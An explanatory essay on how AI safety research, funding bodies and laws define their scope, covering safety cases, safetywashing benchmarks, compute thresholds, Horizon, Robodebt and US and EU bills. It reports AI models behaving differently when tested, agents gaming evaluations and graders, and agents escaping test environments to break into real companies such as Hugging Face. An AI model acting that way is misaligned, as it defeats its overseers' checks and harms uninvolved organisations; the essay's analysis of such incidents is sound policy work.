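For each problem, a funder or laboratory can ask whether existing engineering already solves it and, if not, whether an existing method could be adapted to solve it. It should treat the problem as having no existing method only if both answers are no.

Model servers that small teams leave on the internet without a login belong under the first answer. Security engineers know how to add a login, and a tester can confirm that strangers can no longer get in. The money should go to installing and checking the fix rather than to research, because the problem is already solved.

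Showing that an AI system is safe enough to release requires adapting an older engineering method. Engineers in older safety-critical industries write a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. For a learned component, engineers have to rely on test statistics and monitoring instead of tracing requirements to code. They also have to explain why the test conditions resemble real use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people build these arguments for AI and looks for reusable patterns. This work needs a safety engineer and a machine learning researcher on the same team.

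No method exists for finding out which goal a capable agent will pursue in new situations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, accepts that nobody can currently guarantee highly capable systems will act as people intend. A funder can support several competing approaches to this problem but can't reasonably demand a finished tool by a fixed date.

Some problems, such as prompt injection, have to be split. Existing engineering can remove an agent's permission to pay out money, and security teams can adapt their logging to catch early attempts, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. A funder that treated all three parts the same way would either pay for unnecessary research on permissions or assume that permissions were enough.

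Specialists may also give the answer that brings money to their own field. Before paying for a new method, a funder could test the first two answers by giving an engineer from the older field a month to try the problem.

### How definitions have steered public bodies

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US research programme funded by the National Science Foundation and two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years for work on systems with machine learning components. An expert system made of hand-written rules would not have qualified, even if its mistakes were dangerous.

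The programme covered systems that competently achieve unintended objectives but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. A team could apply to study why the bank's payslip classifier fails in new branches, but not how someone might plant a backdoor in it. Both problems involve what the classifier learned from its training data. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards from the programme, which no longer takes applications.

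The UK government moved the boundary between AI safety and security when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the change on 14 February 2025 in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle also said that its work "won't change". A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope and might leave a range of harms unaddressed.

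The institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. Ten days after the announcement, a minister warned in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced 60 research projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Total funding for that programme had reached £27 million. So the institute still funds research on unintended goals, but it no longer focuses on bias.

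The United States remade its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its primary role was more or less the same. The centre changed its name again after a presidential order of September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the federal statute already calls AI, so the term would also cover the bank's three-number regression.

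| Body | What it says it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NSF programme (closed) | Safety of systems with learned components | Defence against adversaries; safety gained mainly through better accuracy |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, criminal and scientific misuse; autonomous systems; influence on people; effects on society | Bias and freedom of speech, under the 2025 announcement |
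| US centre, now CAISSI | Security guidelines and voluntary standards; tests for national security risks; assessment of foreign systems | Its list of duties mentions neither bias nor unintended goals |

In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that tests will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That wording favours dangers that evaluators can already show in a test. But the centre's research blog has a post about agents that cheat in evaluations, so its staff also study at least one behaviour that training produces without anyone asking for it.

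Budgets may matter more than these names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the US centre had about $15 million for the year, while the UK institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

### What 383 papers on AI safety are about

Safety researchers disagree about whether their field is new. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the published research. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening all 2,783, they kept 383.

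Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. They also analysed the words in titles and abstracts, which produced four clusters, and matched these with older work. Safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, for instance, and research on robust classifiers resembles reliability engineering. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of established safety practice, although they don't say what percentage of the research continues it. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that roughly two thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that very few dealt explicitly with human extinction.

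The search made this result more likely. Statisticians and engineers used the word "robust" long before anyone wrote about AI safety, so a search for it will find a lot of work from those fields. The review also left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the discussion of unintended goals takes place, and it stopped at 1 November 2023. Similar subjects also don't prove that one field's research grew out of another's, because two groups can work on the same problem without reading each other's work.

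The group names can also be misleading. "Undesirable behaviour" was the smallest of the eight groups, but many papers on agents whose goals differ from people's preferences were in the fourth largest, "lack of control enforcement". The review is good evidence that safety research is about much more than extinction, but weaker evidence that older engineering already covers that research.

### Whether safety needs a field of its own

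Kasirzadeh argues that treating AI as an exception wastes what other industries have learned. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity all build in redundancy, monitor continuously, and combine technical standards with rules that change with new evidence. An AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses could start now. Legislators could also target observable failures without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. A debate dominated by extinction draws attention away from engineers fixing today's unreliable systems.

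The case for a separate field is that a capable model can break the assumptions these methods rely on. If two independent checkers each miss 1% of bad loans, together they miss one in 10,000. If both are copies of the same model and share a learned flaw, they may miss nearly one in 100, so the second checker adds almost nothing. Monitoring is also less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as some models do. The UK AI Security Institute points out that safeguards against misuse are not designed to withstand a misaligned model that deliberately works around them.

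Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always grown step by step, and that simple aircraft inspections developed into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This is a good reply to those who dismiss today's fixes as useless for later systems. It is less convincing for unintended goals, because an AI system could behave well only while it is being tested, whereas a cracked wing stays cracked during an inspection. Developers also may not have decades, since models change so much from year to year.

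AI safety and the older fields need each other's methods. Research on AI control, which the UK institute supports, tries to keep a system safe even if its model is working against its operators. It borrows from cybersecurity by having testers play the part of the hostile model, as security testers play the part of an intruder. Most of the money for systems already in use should probably go to proven methods. Research on unintended goals needs a separate budget, because a proposal for it will usually lose to one that promises a measurable improvement within a year.

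### Testing whether safety research is distinct

A funder also has to know whether a safety project will achieve anything that better models wouldn't achieve anyway. NSF excluded projects that improve safety mainly through accuracy for this reason, but it left the judgement to reviewers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

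They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and combined them into a single capability score, using the weighted combination on which the models differed most. Then they compared each model's rank on that score with its rank on a safety benchmark. If no models tie, the formula for this rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

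| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
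| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely follow general capability.

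A benchmark's scoring formula can be enough to cause this. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly and always reports 95%. The first model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, and the second is slightly overconfident. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It gives the first model 0.24 and the second about 0.09. The second model scores better because it answers more questions correctly, although researchers often use the Brier score to measure how well confidence matches accuracy. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

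A funder could use these results to avoid funding work on problems that larger models will probably solve, and to prioritize problems that get worse as models improve. But the correlations don't show why two scores rise together. A company that can afford a more capable model may also spend more on safety training, which could account for some of the improvement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as hidden backdoors, so their method can't rank the newest problems.

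This test only partly supports each side of the dispute over a separate field. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research, partly because benchmarks of what people prefer mostly measure ability. Yet their sycophancy result supports the view that some learned tendencies won't disappear as models improve. So do the later experiments on OpenAI's o3, in which versions with more training sided more with their grader. Work on such tendencies counts as distinct research under the test, but a project that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may not.

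### Rediscoveries and gaps

Dividing research badly between fields can lead researchers to repeat one another's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination. They warn that when researchers in the two fields work separately, those in one can rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. They don't count how often this happens.

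Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, for example, but safety researchers mostly measure lost performance, while ethics researchers look at fairness. Suppose the bank's regression had a 10% error rate for each of two groups, and the bank starts using it in a new region where 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to the other. If the error rate falls to 9% for the larger group and rises to 19% for the smaller one, the average is still 10%, so a safety team that checked only the average would find no problem.

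Other subjects each appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered people's inability to challenge automated decisions, and safety papers covered outsiders maliciously tampering with agents' reward signals. One person assigned the categories from titles and abstracts, so the boundaries are approximate, but the differences in subject are large.

The worst gaps are problems that every programme can reasonably refuse. Suppose someone inserts false defaults into the bank's loan history so that the regression rejects applicants from one district. NSF's programme would have excluded studying this because it involves an adversary. The UK institute could decline because the harm is bias, and an ethics group might leave the tampering to security specialists. Funders could find such cases by sharing lists of proposals they reject as out of scope and looking for problems that appear on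 every list.

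## Writing laws that cover the right systems and the right risks

A legislature may need years to amend a law that covers the wrong systems, whereas a funder can correct its scope in the next call for proposals. Until the law is amended, some harmful systems stay unregulated and some companies carry out duties that protect nobody. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argues that legislators should therefore not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers.

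Schuett takes six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive (covering cases that don't need regulation given the law's aim) or under-inclusive (leaving out cases that do). It must be precise and understandable, so that people can find out what their duties are. It should also be easy to apply and flexible enough to still apply as technology advances.

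According to Schuett, existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last requirement. A definition based on achieving goals would cover a program that plays games, which hardly anyone thinks needs regulating. It could also leave out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails to achieve its goal, even though it is the kind of car that most needs regulating.

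Schuett would start from the risk a law is meant to reduce, then define the main cause of that risk. The cause might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world. Without needing the word "AI", a law meant to prevent unfair refusals of credit could cover all credit decisions, and one meant to reduce the risk of agents moving money could cover any software that can make payments. The drawback is that legislators have to know the risks in advance.

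The EU's AI Act partly addresses Schuett's objection. Its definition of AI is broad, but its heaviest duties for AI systems apply only to listed uses such as credit scoring, so a game-playing program can count as AI and still be subject to almost no duties. The list of uses can correct for a definition that covers too much, but not for one that covers too little, because it applies only to systems that meet the definition.

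### Five ways to set the scope

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. They chose jurisdictions where no company trains the most advanced models, and counted the EU as one of the twenty. They sorted the definitions by five ways of bringing a model or system into scope. These five ways also work for laws on other kinds of AI.

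| Way of setting the scope | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A model trained on large amounts of data that can do a wide range of tasks | People can dispute whether the words fit |
| Capability or compute threshold | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The number only stands in for what the model can do |
| Context of use | Software that assesses borrowers | It misses harmful uses that nobody listed |
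| Official designation | A model that an authority has formally placed in the regulated class | Companies may not know in advance whether they are covered |
| Type of output | Software that generates images or speech | It misses an agent that does harm by acting |

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Fifteen of these rely on description, type of output or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate models, and South Korea also considers the context of use. In most of these jurisdictions, a company therefore has to interpret a description to find out whether a rule covers its model.

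Only five of the 20 binding instruments in the study define general-purpose AI or a similar class, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do. Schwab and colleagues see this as a mismatch, but leaving the definition out of a binding law is not always a fault, since a fraud law that covers cloned voices can work without defining the model that cloned them.

A vague definition can also leave it unclear who has to comply. Half of the 52 definitions in the study describe a model, and only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. Duties attached to a model fall on its developer, while those attached to a system can fall on a company that uses it, such as a bank. If a law refers only to "generative AI", the bank and its supplier can each argue that the other has to comply.

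### Counting operations

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model does. The usual estimate for a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

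6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 calls a model "frontier" only above 10²⁶ operations. The developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have the extra duties in the EU but none of the frontier duties in California. In the EU, the developer could still try to show that the presumption is wrong.

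Over time, such thresholds become too high for some models and too low for others. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After two years, a developer could match a model that originally took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train using only 0.9 × 10²⁵, just below the EU's line. As chips get cheaper, more models also cross the line, including some that are no longer unusually capable.

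The count also depends on how developers build their models. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. Reinforcement learning after the main training run can make a model much more capable, and so can letting the finished model reason for longer, which uses no training compute. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but that total doesn't reflect gains from longer reasoning.

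Legislators can let another body update the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a full amendment of the Act. Congress Docket summarises a 2025 US Senate bill that sets an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which a rule approved by Congress could replace. Requiring approval keeps elected politicians in control, but it could take as long as passing a new law. The bill's fines start at $1 million a day, so a developer near the threshold would need a much more exact count than the formula gives.

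A compute threshold makes the most sense for dangers that come from general ability, such as help with building weapons. It would not help against unfair lending, because a laptop can fit a bank's regression model in less than a second.

### Harmful systems that learned nothing

One of the worst public scandals involving software had nothing to do with machine learning. Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in 1999, sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. At one branch in 2015, the screen froze while a clerk was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and each further key press recorded the delivery again. The accounts then included £24,000 that had never arrived. The Post Office held the people who ran its branches responsible for such shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Parliament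 quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt would average the A$26,000 total to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looked as though the person had hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. People then had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

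The AI Act would cover neither Horizon nor Robodebt, because people wrote all of Horizon's rules and Robodebt's central step was an average. Yet Robodebt's victims needed several of the Act's protections, such as human oversight and a right to an explanation. A law that follows Schuett's approach and covers decisions about benefits would have applied to Robodebt whatever technique it used. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making works this way. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, and it mentions rule-based systems alongside machine learning.

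Horizon is a harder case, since few people would put a shop's accounting software on a list of dangerous uses. It did so much harm because prosecutors and courts trusted it. In 1999, Parliament had repealed a rule requiring proof that a computer was working properly before a court could use its records. After that, courts presumed that computers were working properly unless the defendant had evidence otherwise, which a person running a village post office could hardly get. The law of evidence most needed changing, and it applies to both learned and programmed systems.

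### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has attracted the opposite complaint. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply above 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover the example model with 400 billion parameters.

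The sponsors narrowed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people across most domains. Both also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Krafft and colleagues found that definitions like these, which compare systems with people, are common in policy documents and best suited to hypothetical machines.

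The main dispute is over systems that fall short of superintelligence. The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It lists six such traits, starting with an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

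Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that already exists. According to the sponsors' press release, current models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus calls a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", although he finds parts of the bill defensible. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says in the same article that China is unlikely to stop if the US does.

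The sponsors argue that waiting is more dangerous. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that they point to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that broke into other organisations' systems, and to companies that promised to pause if their models became unsafe but have done little about it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human input. If that process is fast, a ban on only finished superintelligence would come too late, so the law has to stop something earlier. Some employees of AI companies agree, including an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In reply to the point about China,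 the bill would make international agreements and export controls US policy.

Whether the precursor clause covers too much depends on the law's aim. The sponsors want to stop the leading companies now, so covering their current models serves that aim, though it makes the bill's title misleading. But the clause could also cover systems that nobody is worried about. A program that tries a thousand settings for a small neural network and keeps the best one automates part of AI research, and the quoted words don't make clear whether automating a part is enough. A bank that builds its loan agent on a leading model might also be deploying a banned system.

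A law needs more precise wording when the penalty is prison. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that is "greatly" faster. Casar has since suggested a shorter bill on self-improvement alone. That bill would need to define self-improvement, a term that Reason found the present bill uses once and never defines.

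### Which EU law covers which risk

The EU divides duties among several laws, roughly along the line between learning-specific and general risks. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists attacks that exploit learning, such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices in general. It requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access and supply security updates. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of damage from defective software without proving that the maker was careless.

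| Problem | Most relevant EU law | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the data behind a credit score | AI Act, Article 15 | Only if the system is high-risk AI |
| A product contains an outdated library with a known flaw | Cyber Resilience Act | Only for products on the market, so not software that a bank writes for itself |
| Faulty software injures someone or destroys private files | Product Liability Directive | Doesn't cover purely financial loss |
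| A system wrongly refuses someone a loan | AI Act, data protection law and discrimination law | Which of them applies depends on how the bank reached the decision |

If a high-risk AI product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the EU can treat it as also meeting the security part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This is sensible only if the manufacturer has also considered attacks on the model, since a fully updated product can still contain a backdoor in its weights. Under the liability directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

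None of these laws covers goals that a model picks up in training without any attacker as clearly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice explains how to do this and lists loss of control among those risks, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only the companies that sign it.

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For listed uses such as credit scoring, they moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These dates are no longer just proposals. Schwab and colleagues, whose research closed on 30 July 2026, report that the Omnibus has already removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice general validity. With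 the December 2027 date, Article 15 will start to protect borrowers only nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start to apply on 11 December 2027. That act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. The liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

Federal law in the US has no comparable set of duties. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three major proposals aimed at frontier AI, the most advanced models, rather than at AI in general. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and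 let the government block dangerous models. The bank's rule and regression would fall outside all three, although the rented model inside its agent might not.

The proposals differ in what they mainly regulate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act focuses on release and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also regulate what happens inside companies. It would place government evaluators there, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan had earlier worked with Representative Jay Obernolte on the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft with a separate title on frontier AI.

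A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal research model that caused most of the activity in July's attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule depends on what a model does to others, so it could apply before release. It also makes the exact boundary of "frontier" less important for victims, at least if the boundary is low enough to include the model that harmed them. An error in the boundary would burden companies least under the FRONTIER Act, which imposes no binding standards on them. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to check whether it meets California's compute threshold.

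### How the break-ins test existing law

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got from a test environment into real organisations' systems. It also reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs.

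Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that the laws on hacking, fraud and privacy already cover such conduct and that narrow amendments can fill any gaps. But the main US hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. This gap is fairly narrow, and an amendment such as the SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions could fill it.

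Civil law doesn't always require intent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is an old idea in negligence law and isn't specific to AI, so the difficulty will be in the evidence. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board and their administrator access before the attack, which helps California. OpenAI could reply that nobody had predicted an attack on an uninvolved company. If so, the court will need to decide how precisely a developer must foresee what a learned system will do. This question rarely arises with hand-written software because its code specifies its actions.

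In the EU, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers the tests. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents' attacks on real companies don't seem to qualify, because nobody planned them. The European Commission could instead rely on its own guidelines, under which a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. On that view, a developer's duties can cover tests of a model that it later sells, though perhaps not one that it keeps to itself.

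By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing may also be disputed.

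Incident-reporting rules also have a gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or injury, but the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of that law with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses. The early alerts at OpenAI pointed to such near misses.

### Neutral rules and specific rules

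"Technology-neutral" is used in two senses. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls the AI Act's definition technology-neutral because it depends on what a system does and not on which AI technique it uses, so it covers both language models and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. In the wider sense, a technology-neutral rule applies to AI and other software alike, which the Act's definition does not. Robodebt's victims needed a rule that was neutral in this wider sense, such as one against demanding money on the basis of an average.

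Technology-neutral rules cover Horizon and Robodebt, don't go out of date when techniques change, and can't be escaped by a bank that reorganises its code. But they often apply only after someone has suffered harm. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone has acted. That delay is tolerable for a wrongly refused loan, which a bank can reverse, but not for help with a biological weapon. A general duty to keep software secure also gives engineers little guidance on how to test for a poisoned model.

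Legislators can choose by asking whether a right or duty would still make sense for a hand-written program. A right to challenge a refused loan would, so they should attach it to the decision and not to AI. Compensation for injuries and access controls on a database would also make sense for hand-written programs, so they shouldn't be tied to AI either. A duty to check training data for tampering wouldn't make sense for the bank's hand-written rule, so it belongs in a law on learned components. That law could cover the regression without anyone having to decide whether a regression is intelligent.

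A neutrally worded law can still burden some systems more than others. Ludvigsen finds that language models fit badly with the EU's ordinary security obligations and that most of their weaknesses would shrink if developers used symbolic AI instead. Both, however, have trouble meeting basic duties to trace what a system did. A bank that applied the same security rules to all three of its loan screens would therefore find them hardest to meet for the agent. That burden is justified if the agent is harder to secure, but regulators would still have to explain what evidence they will accept for a component that nobody can check line by line.
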